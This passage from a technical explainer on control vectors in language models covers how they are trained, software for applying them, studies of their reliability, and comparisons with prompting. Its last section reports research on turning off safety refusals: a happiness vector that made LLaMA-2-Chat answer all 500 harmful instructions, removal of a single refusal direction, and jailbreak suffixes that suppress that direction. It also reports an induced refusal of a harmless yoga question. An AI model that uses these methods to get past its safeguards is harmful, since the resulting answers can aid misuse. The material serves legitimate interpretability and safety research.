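As the coefficient fell further below zero, the lie grew from a polite euphemism to a plausible excuse and then to nonsense. Vogel presents this graded control as an advantage over prompting. Putting the untruthful instruction in the prompt also produced a believable lie, about a family emergency, but there is no obvious way to make that instruction a fifth as strong.

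The results with positive coefficients are less convincing. At a coefficient of 2, the model promised to be honest but never mentioned the party. At −0.3, which should have made it slightly dishonest, its reply was franker than the one with no vector. The vector clearly made the word "honest" more likely, but we can't tell from a single question how much else it changed.

All the training prompts concerned how the model itself should speak, but another of Vogel's tests suggests that the vector also affects how the model judges other people. Vogel asked whether someone who wanted to know how to avoid going to prison had honest intentions. Without the vector, the model answered that perhaps they did not. With the vector added, it answered that the person's intentions were honest, and with the vector subtracted, it answered that they were not.

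### Why a large coefficient breaks the text

The collapse at 3 is typical of control vectors. It happens partly because Mistral-7B, like most current models, rescales the activation to a standard size before each layer works on it. The layer's input therefore depends on the direction of the sum $h + cv$ and hardly at all on its length. In the earlier toy model, the neutral activation was $(4,-3)$ and the cheerfulness vector was $(0.6, 0.8)$. With a coefficient of 2, the cosine between the sum and the vector is 0.37, so the original activation still mostly determines the direction. With a coefficient of 20, the cosine is 0.97. Almost any prompt would then produce nearly the same input to the next layer, and the model can no longer stay on topic.

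This doesn't explain why honesty in particular should lead to mentions of pandemics. Vogel guesses that the cause is superposition, or that Mistral had learned to associate the two ideas.

The safe range of strengths differs between vectors. Vogel calls 2 a good middle value, and the model's output was still coherent at that strength with the honesty vector. The example in repeng's documentation asks for a television pitch with the psychedelic vector applied. At a strength of 1 the pitch is colourful but normal, while at 2.2 it ends in a long string of the letter "o". Both scripts apply a mild penalty for repeating tokens, but it did not prevent the repetition.

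### Training on the model's own answers

A template can contrast only what two short phrases can name, and the activations are recorded on text the model didn't write. Some traits, such as flattery or a habit of inventing facts, become apparent only over a whole answer. Three papers from 2026 therefore have the target model answer questions in both characters and average its activations over its answers. All three build on the pipeline from *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025).

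Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the pipeline in *PERSONA* to make vectors for ten personality traits, the two poles of each of psychology's "Big Five" dimensions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was given a description of each trait and wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector for each trait is the difference in the model's mean activations between the two sets of answers.

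The remaining 20 questions served as a test. Feng and colleagues added each vector at a single layer while the model answered them, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers with the rubric. Four of the traits show how differently vectors from one pipeline can behave:

| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
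| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already dependable, so that vector could barely raise the score. Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training that resists the trait. That may be right, but a poor vector would produce the same scores. If safety training kept the model from writing selfish answers for the contrast data, the two sets would have differed little and the vector would have captured little of the trait.

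The choice of layer mattered as much as the coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the average score over the ten traits was 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. For carelessness, the scores were 15.6, 84.4 and 17.5. Feng and colleagues used the same coefficient at every layer, so some of the lower-scoring layers might have done better with a larger one.

### Discarding bad answers

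A model doesn't always show the trait its system prompt asks for. A model with safety training may refuse to give evil answers, for example, and including these refusals in the average for the "evil" side would make the vector partly represent refusal. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed Chen and colleagues in filtering out such answers. They made vectors for seven traits, including evil, flattery and humour, using five instructions for each side and 20 questions per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 on both.

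Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, use the same kind of filter and write out the averages that follow it:

$$s^{\pm} = \frac{1}{|D_{\pm}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\pm}} \frac{1}{L(y)} \sum_{t \in y} h^{(t)}, \qquad v = s^{+} - s^{-}$$

$D_+$ and $D_-$ are the answers kept on each side, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its answer, and $L(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens. The inner sum covers only the answer's tokens. Dividing by length before averaging over answers gives long and short answers equal weight.

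A steered model can give incoherent answers even if the training data for its vector contained only coherent ones. Wu and Henriksson applied their vectors, with a coefficient of 2 at one middle layer, to models answering exam questions for pupils aged about 13 to 16. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, and they converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards humour lowered the average mark by 0.42, and steering towards any of the seven opposite traits, even "factual", also lowered it. Some answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no statistically significant change with the same coefficient. Marks fell far more on open-ended literature questions than on factual science questions.

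Wu and Henriksson also had the steered models do the marking. Models steered towards evil or rudeness marked more harshly, and models steered towards goodness or optimism marked more leniently. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the evil vector raised the average mark by 0.233. With about 200,000 judgements, this experiment was much larger than Vogel's prison question, but both found that a vector trained on how the model should behave also changes how it judges others.

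Coefficients from different setups are not comparable. In repeng, a coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 2 at each of 13 layers. In Wu and Henriksson's experiments, it changes only one layer, adding twice the full average difference between the two sets of answers.

### Does it matter which model writes the prompts?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading commercial model at the time, and a pipeline that depended on such a model would be less useful to hobbyists. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the process with smaller open-weight models writing the system prompts. They applied all the resulting vectors to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared them on PersonalityBench, a separate test with about 90 questions for each of the five dimensions.

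| Source of the system prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

Even the smallest model's prompts produced vectors that beat activation addition, which scored 8.20, and a single-adjective instruction, which scored 8.39. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a frontier model, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The method works when a small model writes the training prompts, but prompting with a full, model-written description of the trait scored slightly higher, at 9.43, and needs no access to activations. Only the vectors from Claude's prompts beat that score.

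Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by further training, reached 9.61 and varied less from answer to answer. The best vectors matched it on average while using far fewer resources.

### Templates, written prompts and judged answers compared

The methods differ in what they hold fixed, and so in what can leak into the vector unnoticed.

| | Template | Model-written prompts | Judged answers |
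|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About a minute with the target model alone | Also a stronger model's help, and time for the target model to write answers | Also a judge's scores for every answer |
| Control | Every word matches except the persona | Several wordings for each side, and questions suited to the trait | Only answers that show the trait and make sense |
| Possible leaks | Other associations of the persona's words | The prompt writer's idea of the trait, and the length and style of the answers | The judge's idea of the trait, and different questions on the two sides |

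The target model answers each of 20 questions once under each of ten instructions, five for each side, which gives 200 answers per trait. Scoring each answer for both the trait and coherence takes 400 judgements. This is still little compute by the standards of machine learning, but the process now takes more than a minute and more than one model.

The extra work ties the vector more closely to behaviour, because the vector comes from answers in which the model showed the trait. But the paired answers no longer share a suffix. A cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question differ in vocabulary, length and layout as well as mood, and any consistent differences go into the average. Using five different instructions reduces the influence of any one phrase, but it can't remove other patterns that the cheerful answers have in common.

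Filtering can also leave the two sides with different mixes of subjects, which biases a difference in means. Suppose the target model refuses to be evil whenever a question mentions children, and the judge discards those refusals. The evil side then has no answers about children, while the good side has plenty, so the vector partly reflects that difference in subject. This can happen in Wu and Henriksson's method because they average the two sides separately. Dropping a question from both sides whenever either answer is discarded would prevent it, but would leave a smaller dataset.

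None of the three papers compares a template with judged answers on the same trait and model, so the choice between them depends mostly on such arguments. A template has the advantage that anyone can read the pairs and see exactly how they differ, provided two opposed phrases can capture the concept. But a template of half-finished facts seems a poor substitute for the answers themselves when the concept is a habit in how the model answers.

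### Software for training and applying vectors

Theia Vogel's library remains usable, although its releases had become infrequent by 2025. According to the piwheels package listing *repeng*, version 0.1.0 was released on 21 January 2024 and version 0.4.0 on 14 December 2024, and the latter was still the newest in May 2025. Version 0.4.0 added support for sparse autoencoders. Vogel's website still named her as the maintainer in August 2026.

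According to its documentation, the repeng library cannot train vectors on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Many of the largest open-weight models now have this design. This is a limitation of the software, not the method, since Wu and Henriksson steered gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model.

A user can export a repeng vector to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers. The vector can then steer quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Debian's manual for the llama.cpp server lists options for adding several vectors at once, scaling each one and restricting them to a range of layers. llama.cpp also has its own tool for making vectors, using either PCA or the mean. The tool's instructions, in Debian's source archive, recommend applying the result only above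 layer 10. Some models used to lack support for control vectors, but NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416* records a 2026 update that added it for Qwen3.5 and all the remaining models.

Companies that serve many users at once need faster software, and they often use the open-source engine vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vLLM by itself still cannot modify activations. The paper's plug-in, an open-source project from IBM, adds this ability and lets each request specify its own vector, coefficient and layers, so a server can steer one conversation without steering the others. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a plug-in from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also steers individual requests and can handle models with a trillion parameters.

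Steering slows the inference engine vLLM only a little. *EasySteer* reports that adding vectors at all 28 layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters cut vLLM's throughput by 6.5% on long texts and 12.3% on short ones. On long texts, the steered engine produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 317 for repeng, mainly because vLLM processes many requests together efficiently. With one request at a time, vLLM produced 57 tokens per second and repeng 35.

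Perin and colleagues avoid the need for special software by turning the control vector into a permanent change to the weights. They take a weight matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream and add to it

$$\alpha\,\bar{s}\,w^{\top}, \qquad w = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^{\top} v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the control vector scaled to length one, $\alpha$ is a coefficient, $\mu$ is the average input to the matrix, and $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's main input directions and their strengths. For an input $x$, the edited matrix produces its usual output plus $\alpha (w^{\top}x)\,\bar{s}$. The push is always along the control vector, but its size now depends on the input. The signs ensure that it points the right way for the average input, because $w^{\top}\mu = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu^{\top} v_i|$, which can't be negative.

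In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary steering raised the score for evil answers from 0 to 14 out of 100, while editing the weights raised it to 63. The comparison used the strongest setting of each method that kept the answers reasonably coherent. In Qwen2.5-7B, both methods gave a flattery score of about 90. An edited model runs in any software that can run the original, but its owner can no longer adjust the steering strength for each request.

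## How reliable are the vectors this produces?

Training a control vector comes down to a subtraction, and a subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sides of the data, intended or not. With a difference in means, the result is roughly

$$v = \Delta_{\text{concept}} + \Delta_{\text{other}} + \text{noise}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ covers anything else the positive examples share and the negative ones lack, such as vocabulary, length or subject. Doubling the number of pairs cuts the noise by about 30% but leaves $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ exactly as it was.

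### Contaminated concepts

Vogel's post on vgel.me describes a vector that went wrong in this way. To make Mistral-7B more self-aware, Vogel contrasted a persona "with deep self-knowledge" with one that had none, then asked the model what it was made of. Without the vector, the model replied that it was a language model with billions of parameters. With the vector, it described itself as a system for understanding human emotions and claimed to recognise emotional states of its own. Vogel concluded that the vector had become entangled with human emotion. Other wordings had other unwanted effects, and any mention of mindfulness made the model talk like a therapist. This is probably because most writing about self-awareness concerns people and their feelings, so the model associates phrases that name the concept with human emotion.

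A "left-wing" vector captured left-wing vocabulary without the matching opinions. When asked who it was, Mistral with this vector added called itself an exploiter in a capitalist system, which hardly anyone on the left would say about themselves.

The honesty vector is harder to interpret. As described earlier, it changed the model's answer about whether a stranger asking about prison had honest intentions. In Vogel's pairs, an honest speaker always appears together with the word "honest" and the general idea of honesty, so the data can't separate the three. Vogel suggested that such vectors might merely make related words more likely. The prison question can't rule this out, because it contains the word "honest". Pairs that vary someone else's honesty while the model's own role stays fixed would be more informative.

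### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early work on control vectors mostly reported averages, which can hide a lot. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for one trait or opinion, and two chat models of the time, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each set they took a difference in means at the token of the answer letter. They then measured how far the model preferred the answer that showed the trait, $y_+$, to the other answer, $y_-$:

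$$m = \text{score}(y_+) - \text{score}(y_-)$$

Repeating this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitting a line gives a slope for each question. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question.

Every set contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several sets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the model less inclined towards the trait on those questions. For some traits the typical slope was close to zero, so changing the vector's sign or strength would not have helped much.

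Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the trait so that the vector would not simply encode "A" or "B", but the model was still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B for accepting correction and A for knowing that it is a language model. Balancing the letters can keep them out of the average difference, but it can't make the later layers respond equally to both. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others, where its cause is unknown.

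Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer before mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the vectors worked less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

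Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would make the vectors more reliable. They trained vectors for Llama-2-7B on 36 of these question sets, using seven prompt designs that combined instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers in different ways. They trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 further questions. All seven designs worked on average and none was clearly best, but each moved the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of the questions. That share varied far more between traits than between designs, from 3% in the best question set to 50% in the worst.

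These figures include any fall in the preference for the desired answer, however small, so a third of the questions can move the wrong way without a third of the answers changing. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to long answers from current models.

### Agreement among the pairs

Braun and colleagues found that a trait's vector tends to work if the differences for the individual pairs point in much the same direction as their average. Researchers can use this to predict, before generating any text, which traits will steer well.

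The two sets of toy differences used earlier to explain PCA illustrate this measure. The differences $(3,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,2)$ average to $(2,1)$, and their mean cosine with that average is 0.85. The differences $(5,-2)$, $(5,-2)$, $(-1,4)$ and $(-1,4)$ also average to $(2,1)$, but their mean cosine is only 0.44. Difference in means returns the same vector for both sets, but that vector doesn't describe any individual pair in the second set well.

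Across the 36 question sets, steering tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals when agreement was higher. In the six sets where steering worked worst, some differences were at right angles to the vector. How well the vector separated positive from negative activations was also a good predictor of steering success. The two groups formed distinct clusters along the vector where steering worked and overlapped where it failed. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no single direction captures the behaviour.

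Low agreement among the differences is a good reason to discard a vector, and checking for it takes little extra computation because anyone who has trained a vector already has the differences. But a vector can pass this check without representing the intended concept, because contamination need not make the differences disagree. All of the pairs in Vogel's "self-aware" data contained the same two phrases, so their differences could agree closely while pointing partly towards human emotion.

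### Good detectors that steer backwards

Earlier sections described directions that detect a concept well but barely affect what the model writes. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, August 2026) reports more troublesome directions, which detect a concept very well but consistently suppress it when added.

Researchers tested attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts (truthfulness, refusal, corrigibility, wealth-seeking and short-sightedness). They calculated a difference-in-means vector for each head and kept the vectors that ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 85% of the time (80% for truthfulness). They then steered one head at a time, using more than 40 coefficients for each. Steering sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect, and they selected the three strongest such reversals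 for each model and concept, 45 in all. One vector in Qwen ranked wealth-seeking examples above negative ones 97% of the time, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the coefficient rose.

A thermostat shows how this can happen. Its thermometer detects warmth accurately, but warming the thermometer makes the room colder because the thermostat turns off the heating. A head could similarly feed into later computations that counteract what it detects. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found such a mechanism, but they did find signs of the reversal in later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary direction makes those heads register more of the concept, while adding an inverted one makes them register less.

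This symptom can be used to test whether a direction has the right sign without having the model write anything. On 90 directions, half of them inverted, the test was correct 81% of the time. Torop and colleagues applied it to Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads with the best detectors, and reversed the sign wherever the test indicated. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. In Gemma, the standard method left truthfulness at 0.71 when it was meant to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when it was meant to lower it. With the corrected signs, truthfulness rose to 0.82 and fell to 0.65, as intended.

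The 45 cases came from a search for extremes, so they show that inverted directions exist but not how common they are. The gains from changing signs suggest they are not rare among the heads this method selects. Repeng and most other tools described here add vectors to the residual stream instead, and Torop and colleagues did not test whether inverted directions also occur there. If they do, EasySteer would sometimes choose the wrong sign for a PCA vector, because it chooses by checking where the positive examples lie. Steering a few test prompts in both directions would reveal the error.

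### Different vectors, same behaviour

A vector that steers correctly may still not be the model's own representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour is never enough to identify one vector, because infinitely many others would have the same effect.

Their proof assumes that a researcher can read and change activations at one layer, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. It also assumes that the push is small enough for the later layers to respond in proportion to it. The change in the output scores is then approximately $c\,Jv$, where $J$, as before, describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

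$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether such a $v_0$ exists. It must have no effect on the output for any prompt, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. Counting dimensions doesn't guarantee that one exists, because a model has far more output scores than an activation has entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that Llama-3.1-8B's activations effectively varied in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but they measured this on 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 199 dimensions. The later layers also don't necessarily ignore the directions in which activations vary little. Shafran and Geva's finding that only about 1% of directions effectively matter at any one point is better support, but it doesn't show that the same directions can be ignored on every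 prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered each model with a vector from 50 contrast pairs, then with the same vector plus a random direction at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers scored the trait in the answers. On average, the two sets of scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen; effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In a further test with different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

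They also compared a difference in means with a PCA vector from the same pairs. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the scores would also have been similar if neither vector had much effect.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction as long as the control vector, the next-token scores changed by 54 to 105% as much as they had from steering itself. They stress that replacing the control vector with a random one changed the scores more, and that in Qwen adding a direction had only 67 to 73% of the effect of replacing the vector. But replacing a vector with one of equal length at right angles to it is a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as adding the second vector, so we would expect about 71% if every direction mattered equally. The experiments therefore support a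 weaker claim than the theorem: many different vectors produce about the same amount of a trait, while changing other things about the text.

Even the weaker claim means that someone who adds an "honesty vector" and gets franker answers can't conclude that the vector is how the model represents honesty. A low cosine between two vectors also doesn't show that they do different things. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern. Different prompt designs gave vectors for the same trait that worked about equally well, even though their cosines were as low as 0.07. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". Steering can still work, but the result doesn't mean that any vector will work.

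### How many pairs, and where to read them

The number of pairs is the easiest thing to improve. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares a reference vector from 500 pairs with vectors from smaller samples, drawn 25 times at each size, for each of 36 question sets. For most sets, the cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the samples came from the same 500 pairs. Traits that steered well needed fewer pairs to reach a stable vector, as one would expect if the differences between their paired examples are similar.

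Braun and colleagues found that vectors trained on 5 to 30 random pairs varied too much, even for the same trait and prompt design, to compare the designs. With 200 or more pairs, the cosines between vectors from repeated samples exceeded 0.99. Zou and colleagues had found that as few as five pairs could be enough, but they tested how well a direction detects a concept, and used different prompts. A few hundred pairs is a sensible default for steering, and a template can produce them easily. Vogel's pairs are less varied than their number suggests, because many are truncations of the same fact.

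The choice of layer can determine whether a vector works, as the personality experiments by Feng and colleagues showed. Tan and colleagues tested every layer on held-out questions and found that the best one was much the same for most traits, so a search on a few traits may be enough for a given model. They chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen.

The choice of token at which to record activations affected the vectors more than the results. Some of the designs that Braun and colleagues tested recorded activations at an answer that was already filled in, and others at the end of the question, just before the model answered. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, probably because choosing an answer takes different computations from continuing after one. Neither position consistently gave better results.

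### Using the model's own training examples

Most contrast data consist of text that the target model has never been trained on. In October 2026, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues proposed in *Genesis Steering* to use examples from the model's own fine-tuning instead. Such examples already exist for refusal, because safety training typically includes harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They call the difference in means between these two sets a genesis vector.

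Few developers publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B, an open model whose data are public. They made seven vectors, each from 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers. Three vectors used safety datasets from Tülu's training mixture, and the other four used datasets outside it. They tested all seven on Tülu and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but, as far as anyone knows, was not trained on any of these datasets. They scored each vector by averaging the share of refusals it could turn into answers and the share of answers it could turn into refusals.

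| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training mixture? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three datasets from its training mixture beat the other four by 0.066 on average, but without Do-Not-Answer the lead shrinks to about 0.012. The lead grew to 0.090 on Llama, where it should have disappeared if training on the examples were the reason for it. CoCoNot allows the fairest comparison because only some of its examples went into Tülu's training, and the unused ones did marginally better. The results are good evidence that the choice of dataset matters, but weak evidence that a model's own training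 data work better.

Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples when the real data are unavailable. They pooled the datasets, ranked the examples by estimates of whether a model was trained on them, and kept the top 128 on each side. On Tülu, these selections scored between 0.974 and 0.979, while random selections of the same size averaged 0.966 and some did just as well. On Llama, the ranked selections scored between 0.489 and 0.885, all below the random average of 0.943. A random sample would therefore have been safer for a model with secret training data, which is the case the method is meant for.

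All of these scores are best cases, because a prompt counted as reversed if any of up to 12 coefficients worked. An engineer has to choose a coefficient before seeing the prompt. The experiments also cover only refusal, and most other traits have no ready-made pairs in the training data.

### Control vectors against prompts

An instruction used in a contrast pair, such as "pretend you're an honest person", can also be put in a system prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of control vectors and prompting. It tested both on 500 concepts in two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 synthetic training examples per concept. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which was placed before the user's request.

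A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, as when an answer is full of the concept but ignores the request. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each vector on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

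| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection accuracy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |

Difference in means was the best detector in the test, but its steering score was barely a quarter of prompting's. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the score for difference in means hardly changed.

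AxBench is a hard test for simple vectors for two reasons. First, its concepts come from labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many are narrow topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Shafran and Geva found that vectors are bad at introducing unlikely topics of this kind. Second, the contrast data are poorly matched. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the model to be steered wrote the negative ones in response to different requests. Every difference in means therefore includes the difference in style between the two models as well as the concept.

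The low scores for LAT and PCA are weak evidence about how well Vogel's recipe works. The benchmark pairs examples at random for LAT and uses only the positive examples for PCA, so neither method benefits from prompts that differ in only one phrase.

Vectors do much better when the trait is broad and the data is better. In the personality test by Feng and colleagues, the best vectors slightly outscored prompting with a full written description of the trait. That test used a different model and a different scale, but together the two results suggest that prompting is the better way to introduce a topic, and that vectors can compete with it when the aim is to change the model's manner.

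In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They report that sparse autoencoder features can come close to the benchmark's LoRA score if a supervised procedure selects and labels them, so choosing the right direction evidently matters a great deal. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and the rebuttal concerns learned features, not vectors from contrast pairs.

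Vogel cites as an advantage of vectors over prompts that the coefficient lets users adjust the strength of the effect, as in the graded lies to the boss described earlier. A prompt can include words like "slightly" or "extremely", but these don't specify an exact strength, and the model may ignore them.

Changing a vector's coefficient does adjust the strength of its effect, but less precisely than a single example suggests. In AxBench, increasing the strength always made the answers less relevant to the request, and at the earlier layers the concept eventually faded too. The effect can also change abruptly. The carelessness vector made by Feng and colleagues had most of its effect between coefficients of 0 and 1, so most of the useful settings must lie in that range. The same coefficient also affects some questions more than others. Tan and colleagues found a different slope for each input,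 sometimes a negative one, so a coefficient that makes the model a little franker on average can make it much franker in one conversation and less frank in another.

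## Can a control vector make a model comply with harmful requests?

Refusal is one of the easier behaviours to steer. Bodin and colleagues reversed Tülu's refusals with vectors built from examples of refusing and answering. One of the earliest demonstrations of steering refusal used a vector for happiness instead.

### The happiness experiment

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to provoke one of six emotions without naming it. The scenarios contained no harmful requests. They used LAT to find a direction for each emotion in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, then gave the model 500 harmful instructions. The model complied with none of them when they added no vector or the sadness vector, and with all 500 when they added the happiness vector.

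The sadness result rules out the idea that any emotion vector breaks refusal simply by disturbing the model. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful third comparison. Zou and colleagues point to psychological studies in which people in a good mood comply more readily with requests. Tone alone could also explain the result. Refusals usually open with an apology, which suits a sad tone but not an ecstatic one, and a reply that opens with delight at the question is most likely to continue with an answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

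The 100% compliance rate doesn't measure how accurate or useful the answers were. A model that responds excitedly to every request may give little real help with any of them.

Vogel's post on vgel.me has a similar example. Mistral-7B refused a request about making a weapon when its system prompt told it to refuse unsafe instructions. When Vogel added a happiness vector, the model began to answer cheerfully. Vogel notes that Mistral had less safety training than GPT-4 and that there were many other ways around its refusals.

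*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also has internal representations of emotion concepts.

### A direction for refusal itself

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched specifically for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they calculated differences between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the difference that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

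They first removed the direction from the activations, as in the termination test described earlier, and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but removing the direction eliminated most of these refusals. A separate classifier judged many of the answers unsafe, so the models were not just producing gibberish. Removal differs slightly from adding a control vector with a fixed coefficient, because the amount subtracted depends on how much of the direction each activation contains.

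In the second test, Arditi and colleagues added the direction instead of removing it, and the models refused harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the test's questions about stereotypes, misinformation and conspiracies are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

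These results suggest that safety training left the models' knowledge of harmful subjects in place and added a tendency to refuse. If training had erased that knowledge, removing one direction could not have brought it back. The tendency to refuse also seems to be concentrated, since this single change disables most of it.

Arditi and colleagues also linked the refusal direction to jailbreaks that use only text. In Qwen-1.8B, they compared harmful requests with and without an optimised suffix. The suffix reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction almost to its level on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Although this test covered only one suffix and one small model, it suggests that the direction is part of how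 the model normally refuses, and that an attacker can sometimes suppress it through the prompt alone.

### How far "necessary and sufficient" holds

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They call it necessary because models mostly stop refusing when it is removed, and sufficient because adding more of it makes models refuse even when they have no reason to.

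Arditi and colleagues' own comparison with other jailbreaks limits the first half of the claim. They tested 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The benchmark normally includes each model's default system prompt, but they also ran the test without it.

| Model | Attack success, unmodified | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
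|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

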